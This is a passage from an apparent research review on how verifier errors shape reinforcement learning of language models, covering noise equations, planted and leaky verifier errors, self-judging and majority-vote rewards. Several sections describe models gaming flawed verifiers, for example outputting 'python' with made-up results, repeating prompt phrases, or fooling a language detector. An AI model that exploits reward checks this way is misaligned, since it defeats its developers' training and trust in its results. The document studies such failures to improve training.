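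In all three cases, the gap equals J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the first case, the verifier accepts 100% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.8. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the gap is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

### Why random errors mainly slow learning

Rad and colleagues use this gap to describe how training changes a model's answers to a single task. Their *p* is the probability of a wrong answer, which is one minus the solve rate. On average, it changes at the rate

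−η × (J/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* = TPR − J × *p* is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. J/σ is the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations.

The last part of the formula contains *p*(1 − *p*) twice. One factor is there because the trainer can compare correct with wrong answers only if the model produces both. The other is there because the model's preference takes the form of log-odds, and a given change in log-odds moves a probability most when the probability is near 50% and hardly at all when it is near 0% or 100%.

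Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear.
- If J is zero, there is no systematic change, only random drift.
- If J is negative, wrong answers become more common until the model gives no others.

Random errors change J and σ, and therefore how fast the model learns, but *p* can settle only at 0 or 1. As long as J is positive, correct answers, however rare, receive a higher average reward than wrong ones. With enough training, a noisy verifier therefore leads to the same endpoint as a perfect one.

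On a task with a 2% solve rate, a retry loop using the verifier from the earlier examples (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05) can reach at most 27.9% accuracy, because most of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong. But reinforcement learning with the same verifier still pushes the model toward correct answers, since the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and only 5% of wrong ones. The verifier's errors do slow learning, which starts at 50% of the speed it would have with a perfect verifier on this task and 86% on a task with a 20% solve rate.

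Training can also be faster with one verifier than with another that has the same J. The table gives the number of training steps with each verifier, calculated from the equation, as a multiple of the number with a perfect verifier.

| Verifier | J | From 80% wrong to 50% | From 50% wrong to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Only false negatives (TPR 0.3, FPR 0) | 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
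| Only false positives (TPR 1, FPR 0.7) | 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

False positives do more harm than false negatives while the model is usually wrong, because there are many wrong answers for the verifier to accept. The reverse is true once the model is usually right.

### What the analysis assumes

The equation treats each task separately and assumes that a verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, that updates are small, and that they average over infinitely many samples. In practice, groups are small. On a task with a 2% solve rate, 85% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer in one of these groups, the update rewards only wrong answers. Rad and colleagues compare this sampling noise to genetic drift in a small population.

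A task that the model never solves stays unsolved, as noted earlier, and learning starts slowly on a task it rarely solves. With a perfect verifier, *p* falls about 46 times more slowly at a 2% solve rate than at 50%, where learning is fastest.

J can also vary from task to task. A verifier with a positive average J may have a negative J on a task whose tests require incorrect behavior, and the equation predicts that the model will get worse on that task.

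The shared endpoint disappears if the developer adds a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that *p* then settles where the reward's pull balances the penalty's. A noisier verifier weakens the reward's pull, so the model ends up wrong more often. If a model starts out wrong 80% of the time and the penalty's weight is a tenth of the learning rate, then by their equation it ends up wrong about 13% of the time with a perfect verifier and about 39% of the time with the verifier in the table that makes only false negatives.

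### The experiment with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the analysis by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They used the problems' test suites as the oracle and randomly flipped its verdicts to set the error rates. They trained for two passes through the data (1,410 steps) without a KL penalty and repeated every setting five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate validation problems on the first attempt.

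| J | FPR | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. The experiment can't confirm that the noisy and clean runs reach the same endpoint, because training stopped after two passes, when the noisy runs were still well behind. A developer with a fixed budget would end up with a worse model if learning is slower.

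At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The standard deviation explains this better than the account Rad and colleagues give. The model was wrong about 87% of the time at the start, and at that point, according to the equation, training is more than twice as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives. Rad and colleagues connect the result to how quickly the last errors disappear late in training, but by their own formulas, late progress is faster without false negatives, the setting that did worse.

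The collapse at a J of −0.1 is surprisingly deep for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have started writing answers longer than the length limit. The training software gave such answers zero reward, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

A verifier that always accepts a particular wrong answer rewards it as much as a correct one. Rad and colleagues show that when a task has several correct solutions, GRPO concentrates on the one that was most common at the start, and the others disappear. Their calculation depends only on rewards, which suggests that GRPO may also concentrate on a wrong answer that the verifier always accepts, if that answer was the most common at the start.

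When the verifier's errors are persistent, a positive J does not guarantee that the model improves. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and a particular wrong answer 15% of the time, and the verifier always accepts both and rejects everything else. J starts at 0.83, yet by this reasoning the model ends up giving only the wrong answer. If the wrong answer had started at 5%, the model would have stopped giving it.

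Egashira and colleagues, who ran the "python" experiment described earlier, compared many such errors on the same kind of decimal sums. They trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and could check every answer exactly. Before training, both models solved at most about a fifth of the sums. The table shows the share each model solved on the first attempt after training.

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
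|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

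Egashira and colleagues describe three outcomes. The first is delay, in which the model learns more slowly but reaches a similar result. Random errors mostly had this effect, but OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of correct answers, which is more than a delay within the 500 steps.

Persistent false negatives also caused only a delay, because the model could learn to avoid whatever the verifier rejected. Even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese, and OLMo fooled the language detector by adding repetitive words. But a model can't avoid false negatives that cover a whole subject, so it learns nothing from that subject.

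The second outcome is a plateau. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the models quickly learned to get close enough, and by about step 50 nearly every answer passed. Learning then stopped because rewards within each group were almost identical. The models still had some of the ability to solve the sums. After training with the "Certainly" error, the Qwen model solved only 64.3% of sums on the first attempt but 90.0% within 16 attempts, almost the same as the 91.0% after clean training.

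The third outcome is collapse, which "python" caused. The verifier accepted every correct answer throughout, so J never fell below zero, but the model lost its ability to solve the sums. Even with 16 attempts at each sum, it found a correct answer to only 4.0% of them.

### Predicting the outcome from the trigger

"Certainly" and "python" had such different effects because an answer that began with "Certainly" usually went on to work through the sum, whereas "python" led to code that was never run and a made-up result.

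Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage. They calculate each answer's advantage using the oracle's rewards, then average it over the answers that contain the trigger. In a group of four with two correct answers, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. A word that appears in both correct answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +0.33, while a word that appears only in a wrong answer has −1.

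To see how well this predicts the outcome, they used 10,240 answers from the untrained OLMo model to find three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of answers. They then ran a separate training run for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of initial answers | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
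|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct answers and led to a plateau. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage either disappeared or became dominant, depending largely on how common they were at the start. The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, which the model learned to repeat instead of solving the sum.

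The initial error rate does not predict these outcomes. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered OLMo's score by 6 points, whereas accepting answers that contained a phrase found in an eighth of its answers destroyed its performance. In another test, Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted approximate answers on both sides of the right value with stricter ones that accepted them only above it or only below it. The stricter verifiers accepted half the range of wrong answers but led to worse results, probably because they pushed the model consistently in one direction.

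A verifier error also does less damage if it occurs only some of the time. When the verifier accepted "python" answers 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% it was close to normal. In these cases a correct answer receives a higher average reward than "python" does, so the model can still increase its reward by solving the sum.

The same verifier error can affect two models differently. The error triggered by the word "python" had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned and never wrote that word. Accepting approximate answers made this model collapse at most of the tolerances tested, whereas the other models plateaued. To predict the damage, a developer therefore has to label answers from the model being trained and check what the accepted wrong answers have in common.

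These experiments used simple sums and deliberately planted errors, but real judges can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite a run by Zhao and colleagues in which the judge tended to approve generic opening phrases. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Li and colleagues used a pass/fail judge in 10 runs on mathematics problems, and 5 collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

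### A controlled test with leaky unit tests

Ordinary test suites also make persistent errors, but they aren't designed to be exploitable. In a preregistered experiment, Zhang tested whether these errors harm training in practice. Zhang fixed the main question, the analysis and the threshold for a meaningful loss before collecting the data.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO in two experimental arms that differed only in the tests that determined the reward. The leaky arm used the original MBPP tests, about three per task, while the hardened arm used only the additional tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Both arms used the same 250 MBPP tasks and ran for 400 steps, with five random seeds per arm.

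Zhang then tested both arms on 292 new tasks from MBPP and HumanEval+, sampling eight programs per task and scoring them with the additional tests. The hardened arm scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The upper bound on the loss from leaky tests was 0.75 points, half the preregistered limit of 1.5. The loss also stayed within the limit for two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families.

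This is good evidence against a large loss, but training had only a small effect to begin with. It raised the pass rate by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that improvement. Zhang notes that the experiment could not reliably detect true differences between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

The leaky tests rewarded a lot of wrong code. Zhang examined all 2,821 recorded programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the additional ones. Of these, 1,342 (47.6%, 95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%) were truly wrong. The rest failed because of faulty additional tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the estimate fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then 47.6% as Zhang found more faults in the tests. The shares for the other two models were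 45.4% and 62.8%, but Zhang checked the programs behind the 62.8% figure least thoroughly.

The hardened arm was an imperfect comparison because it rejected some correct programs. The experiment therefore compared a reward with more false positives to one with more false negatives. A perfect verifier might have done better than either.

In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed the original tests failed the additional ones, so wrong programs could have become more common during training. But the share of such groups did not grow, and the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the leaky tests selected mistakes the models already made and did not introduce new ones.

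The results probably differ from those of Egashira and colleagues because of how widely each error applies. "Python" earned a reward on every sum, so a model could learn it once and use it everywhere, whereas a gap in the tests for one MBPP task rewards a mistake specific to that task. The wrong programs also varied. On the task that produced the most, all 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. Larger models, longer training or a test harness with the same weakness on every task could give a different result.

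The errors did inflate the training score. Average reward was 8.37 points higher in the leaky arm, with no corresponding advantage on new tasks. Zhang could locate the problem tasks before training with a simple audit, sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recording how many of the passing programs failed the additional tests. On tasks where the audit found a leak, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

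It remains unclear whether the leaks hurt performance on the kind of tasks where they occurred. On new tasks whose original tests were leaky, the arm trained with hardened tests was 1.6 points ahead for the Qwen model but 1.4 points behind for the DeepSeek model.

### Random flips and wrong answer keys

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports that a model learned almost as well with many wrong verdicts as with none. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports large losses, but it studied different errors at different rates. The current version of the first paper also makes more modest claims than its title suggests.

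Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up in training, they reversed the test results of the whole group with a fixed probability. Without noise, the average reward on 90 validation problems late in training was 0.890. The reward stayed within one percentage point of this when they reversed up to 20% of groups and fell by about two points at 30%. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. The 95% interval for the change at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so they do not claim that 20% is generally safe.

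Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise. It flips the sign of every advantage but keeps its size, so the average signal is multiplied by J, which here is 1 − 2 × the error rate. At an error rate of 20%, 60% of the signal remains. This result agrees with Rad and colleagues' analysis.

Flipping verdicts individually appears to harm training more than flipping them for a whole group. At a 10% flip rate, Plesner and colleagues got a best validation reward of 0.864 when they flipped the results of individual programs and 0.891 when they flipped whole groups, compared with 0.900 without noise. Only two runs used individual flips, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. If all eight answers in a group are correct, neither a perfect verifier nor a whole-group flip produces a signal. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, 57% of such groups contain at least one rejected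 answer, and the update discourages a correct answer. All-correct groups become more common as the model improves.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that judged whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best validation reward was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward peaked at 0.704 and later fell to 0.652, even as the scores the judge gave kept rising. They trained with each judge only once, so the cause of the decline is uncertain, but the smaller judge was clearly not good enough in this case.

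Zhu and Kang studied errors in the answer key, which recur every time the same question is used. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 mathematics problems whose keys contained wrong answers that the same model had produced. When a key is wrong in this way, the verifier rejects every correct answer and rewards one of the model's own mistakes. With every key wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than after training with correct keys. The losses on other mathematics tests were similar.

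At lower error rates, the two papers' results are much closer. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and more than 3 points when 50% were wrong. Five modified training algorithms, including one that corrects for estimated error rates, did about as well as ordinary GRPO with 50% of the keys wrong.

Wrong answer keys can do less harm than random reversals at the same rate. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model learned nothing when the trainer reversed the rewards on half of the questions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 50% of the time, gives the key's wrong answer 10% of the time and gives other wrong answers 40% of the time. The wrong key gives a J of −0.2, because it rejects every correct answer and rewards one fifth of the wrong ones. Reversing the verdicts rewards all of the wrong answers and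 gives a J of −1. If half of the questions have one of these errors and the rest are graded perfectly, the average J is 0.4 with wrong keys and zero with reversed verdicts.

Naturally occurring mistakes in answer keys can still lower accuracy considerably. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original 600 examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected set.

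Gupta and Joshi conclude from a survey of 58 studies that the structure of verifier errors matters more than their rate. The experiments here support that conclusion, although the rate still determines the loss when errors are random or training time is limited. Knowing that a verifier is wrong 20% of the time is little help in predicting the result of training without also knowing whether the errors repeat, whether one behaviour triggers them across many tasks, and how often the model already shows that behaviour.

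### The dispute over random rewards

In 2025, some researchers reported that models improved even when the rewards contained no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model on answer keys they believed were all wrong. According to Zhu and Kang, MATH-500 accuracy rose by as much as 24% and came within 5% of the result with correct keys. Shao and colleagues suggested that training had brought out reasoning habits the model had acquired in pretraining.

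Zhu and Kang checked these keys and found that many were actually correct, including eight in a first sample of 20. The original labels had missed some valid answers, and the answer matcher had failed to recognise others. After a fuller check with language models and manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the data. Their loss of 9 points comes from training on the remaining data.

A model trained on these wrong answer keys did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box, so much of the apparent improvement in mathematics may have come from learning the format. The wrong keys also reduced coverage. The trained model did better than the untrained one on a single attempt but solved up to 6.1% fewer problems when given several attempts.

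Removing the correct keys settles only part of the dispute, because a random reward differs from a wrong key. A random reward, such as a coin toss, has a J of zero, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts no systematic change. Zhang nevertheless accepts that random rewards produced large gains on MATH-500 and attributes them to a bias in GRPO's clipping, the limit on how far an update can change an answer's probability. The equation leaves out this effect because it assumes very small updates. Zhu and Kang instead tested random answer keys, which reject nearly every answer, and training on them left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before.

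The dispute shows the risk of relying on a single model. If a model already has a useful behavior that it shows only sometimes, almost any reward may bring it out, and a bad verifier will look harmless. Gupta and Joshi report that in Lv and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is still 0.4 and learning should, in theory, only slow down.

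A decline in performance during training with a noisy verifier may have a cause other than the noise. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the validation reward of Llama 3.1 8B fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training, even with error-free tests. Much of the evidence on random errors, including Rad and colleagues' experiment and most of the repeated runs by Plesner and colleagues, comes from Qwen models. A developer testing whether a verifier is good enough should therefore compare it with an error-free reward, a random reward and a reward for format alone, on models from more than one family.

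## When the model is its own verifier

Test suites and answer keys take a lot of work to produce, and many tasks have none. Developers therefore sometimes have a model check its own answers by asking it to judge them, measuring its confidence in them, or taking a vote among several of them. None of these methods adds new information about the task. They help only if the model can recognise a correct answer more reliably than it can produce one. Nothing else in the loop catches the mistakes it fails to recognise.

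### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model can gain this way. A generator *f* produces many answers to each question, a verifier *g* scores them, and a filter keeps the answers with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in accuracy:

gap(*f*, *g*) = accuracy of *f* after filtering by *g* − accuracy of *f*

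In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model. Suppose the model writes ten answers to a question, four of them correct, and accepts three of the correct answers and two of the wrong ones. Three of the five accepted answers are correct, so filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 points. With an accept-or-reject filter, this gap equals the most that unlimited retrying can add to the accuracy of a single attempt.

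A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain. In the example, the relative gap is 20/60, or 33%.

The study tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, all released by 2024. Each model generated 128 answers per question and assessed each answer once. On school arithmetic and competition mathematics, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every method of self-assessment. Medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before judging. When the models scored answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

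The results varied more by task. The table gives accuracy and the gap in percentage points for three Qwen-2 models on trivia questions (with the better of two filters) and on 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | +0.0 | 0.6% | +0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | +0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | +0.3 | 8.8% | +17.0 |

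Checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, so larger models gained no more than small ones from checking their own answers. A completed sudoku is much easier to check than to produce, but only the largest models benefited, because the smaller ones couldn't carry out the check.

Song and colleagues also trained Qwen-1.5 models repeatedly on the arithmetic answers the models had accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Part of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format. The share of problems solved at least once in many attempts fell, and Song and colleagues suggest this may be because the models reject rare correct answers.

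The speed of this decline suggests that most of the models' errors are persistent. In the ten-answer example, random errors would leave a gap of 17 points in the second round and 11 in the third, whereas persistent errors would leave none after the first.

### A model of the whole training curve

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tries to predict where such training ends. It measures uncertainty as the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to an answer, so a lower value means more confidence. The solver's uncertainty, U_s, is the average over single answers. For the verifier's uncertainty, U_v, the model writes 16 answers, discards those it scores poorly, and keeps the one it is most confident in after adjusting for length. The model then trains on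 the answers it kept.

The difference G = U_s − U_v drives both quantities down:

dU_s/dt = −α(*k*G − *b*)

dU_v/dt = −β(*k*G − *b*)

Here *t* counts passes through the training data. The constants *k* and *b* describe how strongly the gap drives learning, and α is larger than β because the solver improves faster. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap shrinks exponentially, at the rate *k*(α − β), until it reaches *b*/*k*. The solver's final uncertainty is

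U_s(end) = U_s(start) − α/(α − β) × (G(start) − *b*/*k*)

Suppose the solver starts at 50 and the verifier at 30, α is four times β, and *b*/*k* is 4. The gap then shrinks by 16, from 20 to 4. The solver falls by 4/3 of 16, to 28.7, and the verifier falls by 1/3 of 16, to 24.7. The solver ends slightly better than the verifier started because the verifier also improves.

The equations oddly imply that, if the verifier's starting point stays the same, a solver that starts out worse ends up better, because the larger gap also pulls the verifier further down. That may hold for small differences, but it is hard to believe as a general rule.

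Sun and colleagues trained four small models for ten epochs. On Phi-4-mini, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty, and the model's accuracy on MATH training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. The good fit does not show that the gap causes the improvement, because many learning processes slow down smoothly. The gap is also almost guaranteed to be positive, since the verifier's answer is the one with the lowest adjusted uncertainty among those that pass, so a positive gap adds little support for the theory.

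The theory predicts the model's final confidence, not its final accuracy. Confidence and accuracy rose together for most combinations of model and data set, but not for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH. In some runs with pass/fail self-assessment, accuracy and uncertainty both fell after several epochs. The model was becoming more confident in wrong answers, but it was still improving by the theory's measure.

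In the same framework, outside data helps by improving the verifier. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Compared with self-training alone, this raised two models' MATH scores by 1.2 and 3.4 points, but changed their GSM8K scores by only +0.1 and −0.8. Whether the outside answers came early, late or throughout made little difference.

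### Recognising a fact without being able to recall it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, find a clear gap for factual questions, where Song and colleagues found almost none. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. All the models learned to tell the right answer from a plausible wrong one before they could give it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

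The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues showed the model the correct answer, whereas Song and colleagues let it choose among its own answers. A model that recognises the name of a cure but never produces it has no correct answer to choose. Such recognition helps it check claims from a person, a document or another model, but supports self-improvement only if the model sometimes recalls the fact.

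When the researchers changed a fact and trained models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. The training data stated the new fact without saying that the old one was wrong, which is also how most facts change in practice. A model that checks facts in this state will keep producing false positives on outdated answers.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models, using share index closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events with little coverage, the models could neither recall nor recognise the answer. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with still more they could also recall it. This supports the experiment with invented facts, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers could not control what these models had seen in training.

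### Judging relatives and strangers

A model can also judge answers written by other models. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used nine benchmarks to compare how models judge their own answers, answers from models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. The full study covers 37 models. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy.

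Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger when they judged answers from other models in their family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the tasks accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Self-judging added almost nothing for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, which have had extensive training in reasoning.

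The reason is that a judge often compares an answer with its own solution, so it accepts a wrong answer when it has made the same mistake. Suppose the solver and the judge are each right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own.

| How the two models' mistakes relate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, spread evenly over ten wrong answers | 60% | 4% | 96% |
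| Independent, but always the same wrong answer | 60% | 40% | 69% |
| Both always fail on the same questions, with the same answer | 100% | 100% | 60% |

In the last row, the judge accepts everything, so it adds nothing, even though it is as good at the task as it is in the other two rows. Its accuracy as a judge is 60%, so a developer who looked only at that figure might think it was somewhat useful.

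To test this explanation, Lu and colleagues measured how similar the models' written solutions were. The more similar a solver and judge from different families were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted and the smaller the gain. However, the three arrangements also differ in how strong the solvers are. A strong model that judges other families checks many weaker solvers, whose results have more room to improve and whose mistakes, as Zhou and colleagues found, are easier to spot. Part of the advantage of judging across families therefore probably comes from the solvers' weakness.

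Verifier gain can also overstate what retrying achieves. In the earlier mix of easy and hard tasks, 70% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are correct, but unlimited retries succeed on only 55% of tasks. However, when Lu and colleagues tested their measure against real retry loops with up to ten attempts, it predicted well which pairs of models would gain more.

Gains were larger on mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on knowledge, which agrees with Song and colleagues' results on older models.

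### Revising an answer after self-criticism

A model can also criticise and rewrite a single answer instead of choosing among several. Early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models often got worse at reasoning tasks when they revised their answers without outside feedback. Stechly and colleagues (2024) found the same for GPT-4 on planning and puzzle tasks, though feedback from a reliable external checker did help.

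Revision can lower accuracy even if the critic is better than chance. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and objects to 10% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Its rewrites are correct for 60% of the correct answers it objected to and 30% of the wrong ones. Revision then spoils 3.2% of all answers and fixes 3.0%, so accuracy falls to 79.8%. If the model were right 95% of the time and the other rates stayed the same, revision would spoil 3.8% and fix 0.75%. Revision therefore helps an accurate model only if its critic very rarely objects to correct answers.

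More recent reasoning models criticise their work before they give an answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. They suspect that this self-checking is why a separate round of self-judging adds so little for the newer models. The explanation is plausible, but a model can write about checking without the check finding anything, and the newer models also differ from the older ones in many other ways.

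The early results therefore don't show that current models are unable to correct themselves while they reason. They are still a good reason to test whether another round of revision helps, and to count the correct answers it makes wrong as well as the wrong ones it fixes.

### Majority vote as a reward

A model can also learn from how often its answers agree. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains on questions without an answer key:

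1. Sample a group of answers to a question.
2. Treat the most common final answer as the correct one.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each answer that matches it and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model with GRPO.

Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of training, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. This is possible because a model that often fails a question gives many different wrong answers. Suppose that of 64 answers to a question, six agree on a wrong result, two are correct and the other 56 are scattered. The wrong result wins the vote, so the six answers that match it are rewarded and the two correct ones are not. Those eight rewards are wrong, but the other 56 answers correctly get no reward, so 87.5% of the rewards are correct. Every reward is correct when the majority is right, so if that happens on 37% of questions and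 the rest look like this one, 92% of all rewards are correct.

This figure makes the reward look better than it is. On the question above, the vote rejects every correct answer and accepts about 10% of wrong ones, so J is −0.10 and training on that question alone would push the model away from the correct answer. On questions where the majority is right, J is 1. J averages about 0.3 over all questions, so training may still help overall if what the model learns from the correctly labelled questions carries over to the others.

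The gains on small sets can be large. Gupta and Joshi report that in the *TTRL* experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 after training on the test questions without their answers. The test is small, and they warn that the model may have seen the questions in pretraining. The result is still relevant to a user who wants better answers to a fixed set of problems, but it is less informative about how much the model would improve on new ones.

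### Why longer training collapses

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse continued training on a reward combined with a KL penalty of weight β. If each update ran to completion, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 30% would rise to 54%, 76% and then 90% over three updates. Real updates move only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes, the model ends up giving only that answer.

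They call this sharpening because training strengthens preferences the model already had. In a small experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. The model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model just became more certain.

Sharpening also makes the reward less accurate. In the example with 64 answers, 87.5% of the rewards are correct at first, but if the model learns to give the popular wrong answer every time, none are. Once every vote is unanimous, the share of correct rewards equals the share of questions whose majority answer is correct.

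Under the theorem alone, accuracy would level off there, but in longer training it can fall much further. He et al. trained the same model on about 17,000 problems. At first, majority voting worked as well as an answer key, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. Even with the most stable settings He et al. found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

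For accuracy to fall this far, majority answers that were right must become wrong, so the theorem's assumption of a fixed majority no longer holds. One likely reason is that training on one question affects the answers to others. A model that answered every question with the same number would always agree with itself, so agreement is an exploitable reward of the kind discussed earlier.

Rewards based on confidence fail in other ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, since every additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition. Self-certainty, which rewards next-token probabilities that are far from uniform, declined more slowly, at about the same rate as majority voting. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which self-certainty stayed stable for 150 steps when the scorer changed along with the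 model. In that study, a model trained against a fixed scorer exploited it near step 100. The results of He and colleagues suggest that 150 steps were too few to see the decline.

Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. With 32 problems, the model stayed closer to its original behaviour, and He and colleagues suggest that it changed its answers to those problems but not its approach to others. This fits the success of *TTRL* on small test sets.

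Results on other benchmarks improved even after training on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong. He et al. take this as evidence that training on small sets is safe. It also suggests that some of the improvement does not come from the labels, a possibility also raised in the dispute over random rewards. They ran this test only on a Qwen model.

They also propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, later collapse was associated with larger gains, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They say the test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, which can't be determined without an answer key.

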